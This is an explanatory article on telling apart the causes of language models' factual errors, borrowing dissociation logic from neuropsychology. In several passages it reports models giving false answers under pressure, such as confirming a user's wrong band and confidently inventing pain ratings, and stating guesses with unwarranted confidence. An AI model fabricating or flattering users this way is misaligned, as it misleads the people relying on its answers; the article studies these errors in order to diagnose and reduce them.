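# Telling apart the causes of factual errors in language models

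## Four causes of the same wrong answer

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People routinely ask assistants that run on language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for facts, and some of the answers are false. A false answer can have several causes, which need different fixes, and the wording of the answer rarely shows which cause produced it.

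*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a question that asks which well-known band made its debut at a club called the Boardwalk. The correct answer is Oasis, and the club was in Manchester. Suppose a model answers "Arctic Monkeys" closed-book, meaning without a search engine or document to consult. The mistake is understandable, because Arctic Monkeys come from Sheffield, which had its own Boardwalk, and fans shared the band's early demos under the name *Beneath the Boardwalk*. But their first gig was at the Grapes. The Clash did make their debut at the Sheffield venue, when it was called the Black Swan, so test questions need screening for this kind of ambiguity. An accuracy score records the "Arctic Monkeys" answer only as one error.

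### How a model comes up with a name

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, followed by post-training, which turns the result into an assistant. The model also computes activations for each prompt, which are temporary numbers that vary with the prompt.

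That computation produces a probability for every possible next token. In sampling, the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much of a chance the less likely tokens have. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Experimenters can also write the first few tokens of the reply themselves and let the model continue, which is called prefilling.

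A single wrong answer is weak evidence of what caused it, because a model samples its answers. A model that answers "Arctic Monkeys" once might answer "Oasis" the next time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

### Four routes to "Arctic Monkeys"

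One cause is *missing knowledge*, which means that the model's parameters do not hold the fact. Suppose the model is small and its training text hardly mentioned the Manchester club. Its parameters don't connect the club with Oasis, but they do connect "Boardwalk" with Arctic Monkeys because of the demos, so the model answers with Arctic Monkeys, the best match it has. Rewording the question will not help, except by luck.

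We should expect models to lack some knowledge. Nobody can work out a birthday from other facts, so the training text has to include it, preferably more than once. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model whose probabilities are in line with its training text will err on patternless facts at a rate of at least roughly the share that appeared only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong. The club where a band made its debut is a similar kind of fact.

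A larger model that has learned from plenty of text about Oasis might correctly name the Boardwalk when asked where the band played their first gig, but answer "Arctic Monkeys" when given the club and asked for the band. Researchers call this asymmetry the reversal curse, and Calderon and colleagues illustrate it with the Oasis question. It is one kind of *recall failure*, in which the parameters hold the fact but the model does not produce it when asked. (Several papers write "retrieval failure", which is easy to confuse with a failed document search.) Recall failure may well be the more common problem in the strongest models, which store nearly all the facts in Calderon and colleagues' test.

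Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, propose that a model can miss a fact it has because associations compete. One of their prompts describes a musician who is associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars, and asks the model to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The right answer is Stewart, because Clapton did have a link to the All-Stars, but the model picks Clapton. The record label fits both men, and they propose that training tied it more tightly to Clapton. To test the idea, they trained three models further on invented people and varied how often one of the facts appeared. The more often it appeared, the more the models' later preferences shifted towards the person it belonged to. By the same logic, "Boardwalk" could bring up Arctic Monkeys even in a model that has the Oasis fact stored.

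A model can also have learned a falsehood, perhaps from a web page that mixes up the two clubs. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing errors, puts such cases in a separate category, but they fit the definitions above well enough. If the model hasn't also learned the truth, the case is missing knowledge, and if it has learned both but gives the falsehood, the case is recall failure.

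The third possible cause is *miscalibration*, a mismatch between how confident the model is and how often it is right. Suppose the model ranks "Arctic Monkeys" only slightly ahead of several other bands, and its top answer to questions like this one is right three times in ten. A reasonable reply would be "possibly Arctic Monkeys, but I'm not sure". Instead, the model writes "Arctic Monkeys" as confidently as it would write "Paris" for the capital of France.

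In the last story, the model answers "Oasis" or says that it does not know when it is asked the question on its own. But this user has written that it was definitely Arctic Monkeys, that the quiz starts in five minutes and that "I can't confirm that" is no use to anyone, so the model confirms Arctic Monkeys. This is *pressure-induced fabrication*, a false answer that the model gives under pressure from the prompt, the user or the task and would not give in a neutral setting. The pressure need not come from a pushy user; a form with a compulsory "band" field may be enough. Identifying this cause requires a comparison with a neutral setting, because if the model also answers "Arctic Monkeys" to the question on its own, the pressure did not cause the error.

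### A candidate, then a decision

A language model answers a question in two stages. It produces a candidate answer, then decides whether to assert it, hedge it, or abstain by declining to answer or replying that it does not know. Missing knowledge and recall failure arise at the candidate stage, and miscalibration arises at the decision stage.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) give good evidence for this account in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four options and then with abstention as a fifth. Forced to choose, the model got 63.7% right. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the forced round predicted where it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty did. GPT-4o was more likely to answer than abstain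 when its confidence was above about 77%, and more likely to abstain when it was below.

Kumaran and colleagues then intervened on a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, by adding a pattern typical of high or low confidence to its activations. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest, so confidence does seem to drive the decision to abstain. This evidence is limited because the multiple-choice test supplied the candidate answers, and the two stages describe what the model does, not where in the network it happens. Kumaran and colleagues also count confidence as part of the first stage, since it forms along with the answer. For diagnosis, it fits better with the decision, because misjudged confidence changes how the model presents "Arctic Monkeys", not which band it comes up with.

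A model can state an answer flatly despite signs of doubt. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions and measured, before the first token of the reply, whether each model leaned towards answering or abstaining. These leanings distinguished the two kinds of question well above chance, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones on average. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control, not of knowledge. To a user it looks the same as inflated confidence, and it also counts as miscalibration when judged by the confidence the model expresses.

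Pressure can act at either stage. A user who says "It was definitely Arctic Monkeys" gives the model a candidate answer. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) uses this kind of pressure in some of its tests of sixty models, with a user who insists on something false over four increasingly forceful messages, whatever the model replies. A ban on "I don't know" affects the decision whether to answer. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes a test in which seven models had to rate a speaker's pain from a transcript that provably held no information about it. Six of them handled the request correctly when it was polite. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B confidently made up scores.

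Pressure does not always lead models to answer more often. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), where the models had evidence to read, an insistent user raised gpt-oss's abstention rate by 41 points when the evidence was neutral. A confident statement attributed to the assistant earlier in the conversation lowered abstention, by 32 points in Gemma's case. The insistent user also asked for confirmation, and a model that finds nothing to confirm a claim may simply report that, so it is hard to attribute the rise to insistence alone.

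Because there are two stages, one wrong answer can have several causes at once. The fact may be missing, the model may overrate its guess, and the user may have ruled out any expression of doubt. Miscalibration never fully explains an asserted error, because it explains why the model asserted "Arctic Monkeys" but not why that was the candidate.

### "Hallucination"

Most of the literature uses "hallucination" for errors from all four causes. Kalai and colleagues, for example, define it as a plausible falsehood. Earlier work used the word mainly for text that departs from a source document. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes reserving it for confident errors, which would exclude a hedged answer such as "possibly Arctic Monkeys."

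*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view. It found that 35% of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title defined the term as a confident or plausible error. It also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 thought that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate, and four reported having done so.

The narrower definition accounts for the decision stage but doesn't explain why the candidate answer is wrong, since a confident error can still come from a missing fact, a failed recall or a leading prompt. Kim and colleagues therefore split confident errors further. If some rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does, they call it a confabulation. Semantic illusions are close to recall failures. Confabulations are a mixed group,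 because the model may still store a fact that none of the prompts retrieved.

### Repairs, and the price of the wrong one

Missing knowledge calls for more training data, a larger model or a search tool. Recall failure calls for better prompting, or for post-training that helps the model use what it knows. Fabrication under pressure calls for training the model to keep to the answer it gives when asked neutrally, and for removing any pressure that comes from the operator's prompt.

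The usual proposal for miscalibration is to change what training and scoring reward. Right-or-wrong scoring gives no points for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question, giving one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the model with three chances in ten of being right would lose six points on average by naming Arctic Monkeys. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea in training, where a moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers significantly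 without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

These remedies can be wasteful or even harmful when applied to the wrong cause. Making a model larger is expensive, and it may not fix recall failures. Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts the model had not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version, but recall failures became more common. Search tools can be wasted in the same way. About 15% of the papers in Kim and colleagues' audit concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of those had never tried rewording the question.

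The opposite mistake is to try to elicit knowledge that a model does not have. Kim and colleagues tested seven methods that rely on signs of uncertainty. These methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations they flagged. Methods that brought in outside knowledge still corrected only about 20% of confabulations, which suggests that the added material often lacked the missing fact.

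*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) points out that better calibration can suppress false statements without making the model any better at the task. Teaching a model to abstain when the problem lies with the candidate can also suppress true statements. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and found that reducing the rate to 5% by abstaining meant withholding 52% of its correct answers. A model with a recall failure would learn to reply "I don't know" about a gig even though the information is in its parameters.

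Some remedies do harm elsewhere. Wu and colleagues compared worked examples in the prompt, instruction tuning and training on reasoning problems, and none of them brought consistent gains across all the kinds of error they measured. Training a model to resist pressure from users can also do harm if the model gives the wrong answer without pressure too. It may then keep insisting on Arctic Monkeys when the user correctly objects that it was Oasis.

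## How clinicians infer separate causes from patterns of failure

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, also have to infer causes from wrong answers. Suppose a patient with good eyesight looks at a drawing of an ostrich and cannot name it. He may no longer know what an ostrich is, or he may know but be unable to find the word. Both count as errors on a naming test, but the first resembles missing knowledge in a language model and the second resembles recall failure.

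In *The semantic storage loss score*, Roncero, Nikelski and colleagues (2020) gave several tests to 28 people with primary progressive aphasia, a group of degenerative conditions whose main early symptom is trouble with language. Two of the patients, M.C. and B.M., each named 12 of 64 pictures. The researchers then gave them the first two sounds of each word they had missed, such as "os" for "ostrich". With this help, M.C. named four more pictures and B.M. named 24 more. In another test, the patients heard each name and had to point to the right picture out of ten. M.C. got 24 of the 64 right, and B.M. got 54. B.M. evidently had a good deal of knowledge that the naming test did not reveal, and M.C. had much less.

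### Associations and dissociations

A patient who fails two tests shows an *association*. An association does not prove that both tests depend on the same damaged part of the mind, because a single stroke can damage two separate systems that lie next to each other in the brain.

A *dissociation*, in which the patient fails one test and passes another, is usually more informative. In a *double dissociation*, a term that Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955, a second patient shows the opposite pattern. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) gives a famous example from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, a patient called H.M. could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, but he could not form lasting memories of new events. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, which held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, because H.M. could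 have lost only the later stage.

A later patient, K.F., had a severe head injury. When he heard two digits, he could recall only the first, but his long-term learning was normal. Tim Shallice, who studied him with Elizabeth Warrington, recalled that he initially told her such a case was theoretically impossible. Researchers had to replace the theory with one that included a route into long-term memory bypassing the short-term store for spoken material.

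This reasoning assumes that damage removes parts of the mind without adding new ones. If the brain reorganised itself extensively after an injury, a patient's failures would reflect the new arrangement rather than the normal one. Patients can also find workarounds, so a good score doesn't always mean the usual system is intact.

### Harder tasks fail first

A single dissociation can occur simply because one task is harder than the other. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, point out that many people who can walk normally can hardly run. Both activities use the same legs and lungs, but running demands more of them. Shallice calls this kind of result a *resource artefact* and gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. That isn't evidence that the brain has a separate system for rare words. The same problem arises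 when a language model fails an open question but passes the multiple-choice version, which is easier.

Double dissociations are meant to solve this problem. Many people can walk but not run, while presumably nobody can run but not walk. Running and throwing, however, can each be impaired without the other, since a broken leg impairs running and a broken arm impairs throwing.

However, what looks like a double dissociation can also appear when patients differ only in how much of one mental resource they have lost. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, imagine two patients who have lost some of the same resource, such as attention. The mild patient has lost 25% of it and the severe patient 70%. Scores on one task fall in proportion to the loss, so the patients might score 75 and 30. Scores on another task barely change until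 about 30% of the resource is gone, then collapse, so the patients might score 100 and 10. The mild patient does better on the second task and the severe patient on the first, which looks like a double dissociation.

As Davies explains it, Shallice solves this by comparing the patients with each other on each task. One patient must do significantly better than the other on the first task and significantly worse on the second. The two imaginary patients do not show this pattern, because the mild patient does better on both tasks. Differing losses of a single resource cannot produce such a crossover, provided that having less of the resource never improves performance.

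### How large a difference counts

John Crawford and colleagues proposed statistical criteria for deciding whether a patient has failed one test and passed another. *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations* (Ferreira-Correia, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes these criteria. A patient has a deficit if he scores significantly below a group of healthy people matched on characteristics such as age and education. A *classical dissociation* requires a deficit on one test, a score within normal limits on another, and a significant difference between the two. In a *strong dissociation*, the patient has deficits on both tests, but one is significantly worse.

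The test for a deficit is a modified t-test. If the patient scores x, and n controls have mean m and standard deviation s, then

t = (x − m) / (s × √((n + 1)/n)).

The square root is included because a small control group gives only a rough estimate of normal performance. To compare two tests, clinicians express each score in standard deviations from the control mean, take the difference, and divide it by √((2 − 2r)(n + 1)/n), where r is the correlation between the tests among controls.

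In an invented example, 20 controls average 50 on both naming and pointing, with a standard deviation of 10 on each test and a correlation of 0.5 between them. At the usual 5% level, a deficit requires a t below −1.73, and a difference between the tests requires a t below −2.09 or above 2.09.

| Patient | Naming score (t) | Pointing score (t) | t for the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
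| A | 20 (−2.93) | 45 (−0.49) | 2.44 | Classical dissociation |
| B | 5 (−4.39) | 30 (−1.95) | 2.44 | Strong dissociation |
| C | 32 (−1.76) | 34 (−1.56) | 0.20 | Naming deficit, no dissociation |

Patient C shows why the comparison between tests matters. He officially fails naming and passes pointing, but the gap is two points. (Ferreira-Correia and colleagues use a revised version of the difference test, which is slightly stricter and gives the same results here.)

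The required gap also depends on how strongly the scores correlate. It is a little over two standard deviations at a correlation of 0.5, but only about one at 0.9. Bates and colleagues point out that a gap between two scores is remarkable only if the scores normally correlate. They show that researchers who ignore the correlation can miss large numbers of dissociated patients, especially when the tests are closely related.

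Healthy controls can also be too good at a test. Roncero and colleagues gave their naming test to 20 healthy older people, who averaged 62.81 out of 64 with a standard deviation of 1.00. Against such a group, a few errors look like a serious deficit, and Ferreira-Correia and colleagues warn that skewed control scores raise the risk of false alarms. Such scores also give almost no information about how performance declines as people lose capacity, which is needed to rule out a resource artefact. For this reason, Bates and colleagues prefer to compare a patient with a large and varied group of other patients.

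### Knowledge that is lost or out of reach

Warrington and Shallice proposed in 1979 that some patients have lost stored knowledge while others have lost access to it. They and later researchers looked for signs that would distinguish these *storage* and *access* disorders, assuming the patient is neither feigning nor confabulating (unknowingly filling gaps with false memories).

Much of the evidence comes from comparing semantic dementia with semantic aphasia. Semantic dementia begins in the front part of the temporal lobes and gradually erodes knowledge of what things are. Semantic aphasia follows a stroke in the left hemisphere, and researchers usually attribute it to poor control over knowledge the patient still has. Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2015) compare the two in *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*.

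The most intuitive sign is consistency. A patient who has lost the concept of an ostrich should fail with ostriches every time, whether he has to name one, point to one or match one with a related picture. A patient who has trouble reaching the concept may fail on one test and succeed on the next. Rogers and colleagues report that people with semantic dementia generally fail on the same items from test to test, while people with semantic aphasia are much less consistent. Some consistency can arise by chance, since a patient who misses 80% of the items in each of two sessions will miss about 64% of them both times even if his failures are random.

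Clinicians also look at *frequency*. When knowledge is gradually lost, familiar words and things should survive longest because the brain has encoded them more robustly. Familiarity strongly affects naming and comprehension in semantic dementia. In semantic aphasia, it can have little or no effect on naming, and in some circumstances patients understand rarer words better.

*Cues* should help a patient who has the knowledge but do little for one who lacks it. Helpful cues improve the answers of people with semantic aphasia and misleading cues worsen them, but cues have much less effect in semantic dementia. The kind of cue also matters. Roncero and colleagues used the sounds of words because their patients often volunteered the general meaning ("you can eat it") but still could not produce the name, so a hint about meaning would have told them little new.

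The wrong answers themselves can also be informative. Someone with semantic aphasia is more likely than someone with semantic dementia to call a squirrel "nuts", which shows that they have recalled something related to the picture. People with semantic dementia more often give no answer.

Finally, clinicians look at *presentation rate*, or how quickly the items come. If reaching a piece of knowledge leaves the system briefly unable to respond well again, a patient with an access disorder should do better when the items come slowly, while slowing down shouldn't help a patient who has lost the knowledge. Warrington's test repeats a small set of related items, so that the right answer on one trial becomes a wrong option on the next. Thompson, Robson and Lambon Ralph (2015), in *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia*, found that people with semantic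 aphasia started well on such a test and then got worse. People with Wernicke's aphasia, a disorder that mainly affects the understanding of speech, improved at first. Both groups are usually said to have access disorders, so the term "access" probably covers more than one problem.

Storage and access disorders can also occur in the same person. Takahashi, Meguro and colleagues (2014), in *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory*, studied three patients with semantic dementia who failed with certain items in several tasks, a sign of lost knowledge. The researchers then flashed photographs of items that the patients could still match with their names. The patients named 30%, 80% and 80% of the items when the photographs appeared for 300 milliseconds, and 20%, 40% and 30% when they appeared for 20 milliseconds. The average for six people with Alzheimer's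 disease fell proportionally less, from 93% to 57%. The researchers read the patients' decline as an access disorder on top of the storage disorder, but they acknowledge that the shorter flash may simply have been harder, which would make the result a resource artefact. Viewing time is also not quite the same as the rate at which items follow one another.

### A score for lost knowledge

Roncero and colleagues combined several of these signs into a *semantic storage loss score*, which runs from 0 to 1. Despite the name, a low score means a large loss. The procedure takes about an hour.

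The patient first tries to name 64 pictures of objects and animals. For each one missed, the examiner gives the first two sounds of the name. The first component of the score is the share of missed names that the patient produces with this cue. The patient then takes the pointing test, choosing the right picture from ten in the same category. The second component is the share of the originally missed items that the patient points to correctly. In one place, the paper restricts this to items missed even with a cue, but the published scores fit a count of all items missed in the first round.

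The third component corrects for general severity, since a patient whose thinking is broadly impaired will also do badly at naming. It is N/(N + G), where N is the share of pictures named and G is the share of points scored on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of orientation, attention, memory and other abilities. The component falls towards zero when naming is much worse than general thinking. The final score is the unweighted average of the three components.

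M.C. and B.M. each missed 52 pictures, but M.C. scored 17 out of 30 on the general examination and B.M. scored 10. Cues helped M.C. name four of the pictures he had missed. If he pointed correctly to the 12 pictures he had already named, 12 of his 24 correct answers in the pointing test were for pictures he had missed.

| Component | M.C. | B.M. |
|---|---|---|
| Missed names produced with a cue | 4/52 = 0.08 | 24/52 = 0.46 |
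| Missed items pointed to correctly | 12/52 = 0.23 | 42/52 = 0.81 |
| Naming relative to general thinking | 0.19/(0.19 + 0.57) = 0.25 | 0.19/(0.19 + 0.33) = 0.36 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.54 |

Both averages match the scores that Roncero and colleagues published. M.C. probably knew even less than his pointing suggests, because guessing among ten pictures would have got him about five of the 52 right. The third row is also somewhat suspect, since B.M. does better there only because her general thinking was worse.

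Across the whole sample, the scores followed the expected order. The five patients whom a neurologist had diagnosed with the semantic variant of the disease, in which loss of meaning is central, averaged 0.29. The twelve with the logopenic variant, which mainly affects finding words and repeating sentences, averaged 0.51. The eleven with the non-fluent variant, which mainly affects grammar and articulation, averaged 0.69. This ordering is partly circular, since the diagnosis of the semantic variant depends on poor naming and poor understanding of single words.

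Brain scans provide more independent support. Lower scores correlated with lower metabolism at the front of the temporal lobes, where many researchers locate the store of concepts. The correlation was 0.78 on the left and 0.73 on the right. The scores did not correlate significantly with metabolism in a frontal region involved in executive control, whereas scores on the general examination did.

The formula may not need all three parts. The average of cueing and pointing alone did about as well across all patients, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.73. The correction for severity seemed to help among the logopenic patients, but there were only twelve. Roncero and colleagues weighted the components equally because they had no reason to prefer any of them, and they caution against using the score for diagnosis. The score covers only concrete objects, not verbs or abstract words.

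Separate test results are also more useful for diagnosis than their average, because averaging can hide disagreement between them. Another patient, L.A., named 11 pictures and could not name the other 53 even with cues, yet pointed correctly to about 34 of those 53. The cueing result suggests lost knowledge, but the pointing result suggests that much of it survives. L.A. may have known what the words meant but had severe trouble producing them. The final score of 0.36 hides the disagreement between the two results and puts L.A. close to a patient with the semantic variant who scored 0.39.

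### Do the patterns prove anything?

Critics of the storage–access distinction have argued that its criteria all depend on a theory of how storage and access work. Consistent failure, for example, indicates lost knowledge only if damaged access causes intermittent failure. A patient who completely loses access to the concept "ostrich" will fail every time, even though the knowledge is intact. If the concept itself is only partly lost, the patient might still succeed sometimes.

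The best way to support an inference to separate causes is to state the theory behind it and test it. Rogers and colleagues propose that a hub in the temporal lobes combines what we know about how a thing looks, sounds and is used, and that a separate control network selects what is relevant to the task. Semantic dementia damages the hub, while semantic aphasia damages the control network. The theory predicts that people with semantic aphasia will struggle most when they have to choose among strong competitors, and there is evidence that they do. But it also predicts some overlap between the disorders, because poor control makes the whole system noisy, which should make unfamiliar concepts less distinct in semantic aphasia too. If the theory is right, a frequency effect (worse performance on less familiar concepts) can't by itself show which system is damaged.

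Other critics accept the tests but question what a double dissociation implies. John Dunn and Kim Kirsner argued in 1988 for a stricter criterion, the *reversed association*. Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence* defines it as a pattern in which performance on two tasks changes in the same direction across one pair of conditions and in opposite directions across another. For example, practice might improve performance on both tasks, while a drug improves it on one and worsens it on the other.

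Suppose a single process p underlies both tasks, so that the scores are t₁ = g₁(p) and t₂ = g₂(p). If each function only ever rises or only ever falls, the two scores must always move together or always move in opposite directions. A reversed association, in which they move together in some cases and in opposite directions in others, therefore rules out a single process of this kind.

A reversed association does not show that two processes are independent, although Dunn and Kirsner had claimed it does. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample in which one process completely determines the other, with p₂ = −p₁². Performance on the first task is p₁ + p₂, or p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. Performance on the second task depends on p₁ alone. As p₁ goes from 0.1 to 0.4, both scores rise. As it goes from 0.6 to 0.9, the first score falls from 0.24 to 0.09 while the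 second keeps rising. The scores therefore show a reversed association even though the processes are not independent.

This version of the argument compares experimental conditions instead of patients. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, describe its use in vision research, where people glimpse a shape before another shape masks it. In some experiments, the hidden shape increasingly influences people's responses across conditions, while their ability to identify it declines. A single source of conscious information cannot explain both trends if more of it always increases both measures. Neither measure has to drop to zero, so experimenters don't need to prove that people saw nothing.

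A more awkward objection is that even a simple machine can lose either of two abilities separately without having a module for each. Chater and Ganis systematically damaged the circuit diagram of a basic computer memory element, which can either repeat a stream of letters or hold on to one letter and ignore the rest. Five kinds of damage abolished only repetition, nine abolished only holding, and sixteen abolished both. A neuropsychologist would infer one module for repeating and one for holding, but the circuit has neither, and its main parts contribute to both tasks.

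Artificial neural networks, which include language models, can mislead in the same way. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to copy strings of eight binary digits, but to flip the last three digits if the first four were all the same. Removing one internal unit caused errors on 50% of these exceptions but only 0.9% of the regular strings. Removing a single connection elsewhere caused errors on 41.5% of the regular strings and none of the exceptions.

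The network had only 16 internal units, so each one mattered a lot. In *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, Bullinaria argues that such results are mostly artefacts of small scale. In larger networks, where no single unit has much influence, double dissociations give way to single ones, and the patterns learned first tend to survive longest. This is the frequency effect again, because a network learns common items sooner. But double dissociations continue to appear in simple networks. In *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*, Malharin and Magnuson (2023) trained ten networks to link the sounds of 80 words with their meanings. At every level of damage they tried, random damage to the connections between sound and meaning sometimes hurt concrete words more and sometimes abstract ones. Small size may partly explain this result too, since the networks learned only 80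 words.

Davies accepts that a double dissociation does not prove that separate modules exist, but replies that scientific evidence never provides that kind of proof. Researchers infer the best explanation available, and a double dissociation can make one explanation more probable than another. In a study he discusses, Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained a single network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By a strict criterion, 126 copies lost irregular verbs while keeping regular ones, and one copy did the reverse. So double dissociations can arise without separate modules, but the chance that two damaged copies picked at random would show one is only about 1.3 in a million.

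The question is how that compares with a network that does have separate routes. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence with two routes / probability of the evidence with one route).

Nobody knows how probable this double dissociation would be if there were two routes. If it were a hundred times more probable with two routes than with one, observing it would multiply the odds in favour of two routes by a hundred, and someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against would still be at 10 to 1 against. The calculation also assumes that the cases came up at random. Researchers who search thousands of cases for a striking pair will find one much more easily.

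Diagnosing errors would often not require proof of separate modules, and a weaker claim would be enough. B.M.'s response to cues is useful to a therapist whether or not the brain keeps concepts and words in different places. However, the critics do rule out inferring the cause from a single contrast between two scores.

### On the tip of the tongue

Healthy people also fail to recall things they know. In a *tip-of-the-tongue state*, a person cannot produce a word but feels about to recall it. Roger Brown and David McNeill induced such states in the 1960s by reading students the definitions of rare words, such as "sextant". Students who got stuck could often give the word's first letter or number of syllables, and were more accurate than if they had been guessing. Recall can evidently fail partway, which helps explain why the first sound of a word is such a good cue.

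The *feeling of knowing* is a person's judgement that they would recognise an answer they cannot recall. To test its accuracy, Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions in 1965, had them judge whether they would recognise the answers they could not recall, and then gave them a multiple-choice test. They did better on the questions whose answers they had expected to recognise, though they were far from perfect.

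Asher Koriat later argued that the feeling depends on how much comes to mind during the search, correct or not, rather than on inspecting the memory itself. A music fan with many associations to the name "Boardwalk" might therefore feel sure of knowing which band played there first, even if all the associations are with the wrong band. Knowing a fact and judging whether one knows it are separate abilities, so they need separate tests.

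### Where models differ from patients

A patient gets tired, remembers earlier questions and may learn from the test, so each answer can affect the next, as in Thompson and colleagues' repeated matching test. A language model with no memory feature switched on starts every conversation afresh, so researchers can ask it about the Boardwalk thousands of times, with and without a cue, and each call will be independent. They can then estimate how likely the model is to get that particular fact right, whereas a clinician has to pool a patient's results across pictures of many different things.

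Some of the clinical criteria mean something different when applied to language models. When researchers repeat an identical question, the consistency of the answers depends mostly on the model's probabilities and the temperature setting. With greedy decoding, the model should give the same wrong answer every time, whether it lacks the fact or fails to recall it. A better counterpart to a patient's consistency is whether the model fails on the same fact in different kinds of test. Thousands of calls also make tiny differences statistically significant, so researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference matters.

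Models have no healthy control group. Crawford's method uses matched controls to estimate what the patient could do before the illness. A clinician can safely assume that M.C. once knew what an ostrich was, but nobody can assume that a model ever learned who played their first gig at the Boardwalk. Other models are poor controls because they were trained on different text and may never have stored the fact either. Comparing the same model under different conditions, as Schmidt and Biafora do with people, avoids this problem, but showing that a fact is stored still requires some positive evidence.

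Patients often improve quickly after a brain injury, and if a word comes back without relearning, the patient had not lost it. Models don't recover this way, because their parameters stay fixed until someone trains them again, and training can teach a fact as well as make it easier to recall. When Bullinaria and Chater retrained damaged networks that had units to spare, the networks always regained everything they had lost. A model that answers "Oasis" after further training may therefore have known the answer all along or just learned it.

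## Planning the tests and screening the questions

To find the cause of a language model's factual errors, researchers can do as clinicians do and test the same knowledge in several ways, then infer the cause from which tests fail. They should write down what each cause predicts before running the tests, because they can explain almost any set of results afterwards.

The plan below uses five kinds of test. The first is completion, in which the model continues a text of the kind it probably learned the fact from, such as an encyclopedia article about the Boardwalk that breaks off just before "Oasis". The second uses rephrased questions, which ask for the fact in other words or in reverse. The third gives the model either a cue, which is the first token of the answer, or a multiple-choice question, which includes the whole answer among several wrong ones. The fourth gives the model permission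 to abstain by telling it that "I don't know" is acceptable. The fifth compares a neutral prompt with one that applies pressure.

| Cause | Completion in the original context | Rephrased questions | Cue or multiple choice | Permission to abstain | Neutral and pressured prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Wrong | Wrong in every wording, apart from lucky guesses | No better than guessing | Abstains, if its confidence is sound | Wrong with both |
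| Recall failure | Right | Right in some wordings, wrong in others | Much better | Abstains, if its confidence is sound | Wrong with both |
| Miscalibration | Right or wrong, depending on why the candidate answer was wrong | Confident even when wrong | Right or wrong, as with completion | Still gives the wrong answer | Wrong with both |
| Pressure-induced fabrication | Right if the fact is stored | Right or abstains, if the wordings are neutral | Right if the fact is stored | Right or abstains | Right or abstains when neutral, false under pressure |

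### What each test can separate

Completion separates missing knowledge from recall failure. It provides little evidence about miscalibration or fabrication, since either can occur whether or not the model stores the fact.

Rephrasing the question separates missing knowledge from recall failure only when some wording reliably produces "Oasis". If none does, both causes remain possible. Rephrasing can also distinguish recall failure from a fabrication in which the user has talked the model out of something it knows, because a model with that second problem should answer correctly under every neutral wording.

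Cues and multiple choice can also help distinguish missing knowledge from recall failure, but the two differ only in degree on these tests. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), researchers gave two Llama models the first token of answers they had missed. With this cue, the models corrected about 60% of the errors that they could also correct by thinking, in at least one of 16 attempts, and 27% to 34% of the rest. If success with thinking is a fair sign that a fact is stored, a successful cue only about doubles the odds that it is. A cued question is also easier, so the improvement may be a resource artefact.

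Letting the model abstain identifies miscalibration. It does not distinguish missing knowledge from recall failure, because a model can be rightly unsure in either case. It also does not distinguish either of these from some fabrications, because a model that made up an answer only because it had to give one should decline when allowed to.

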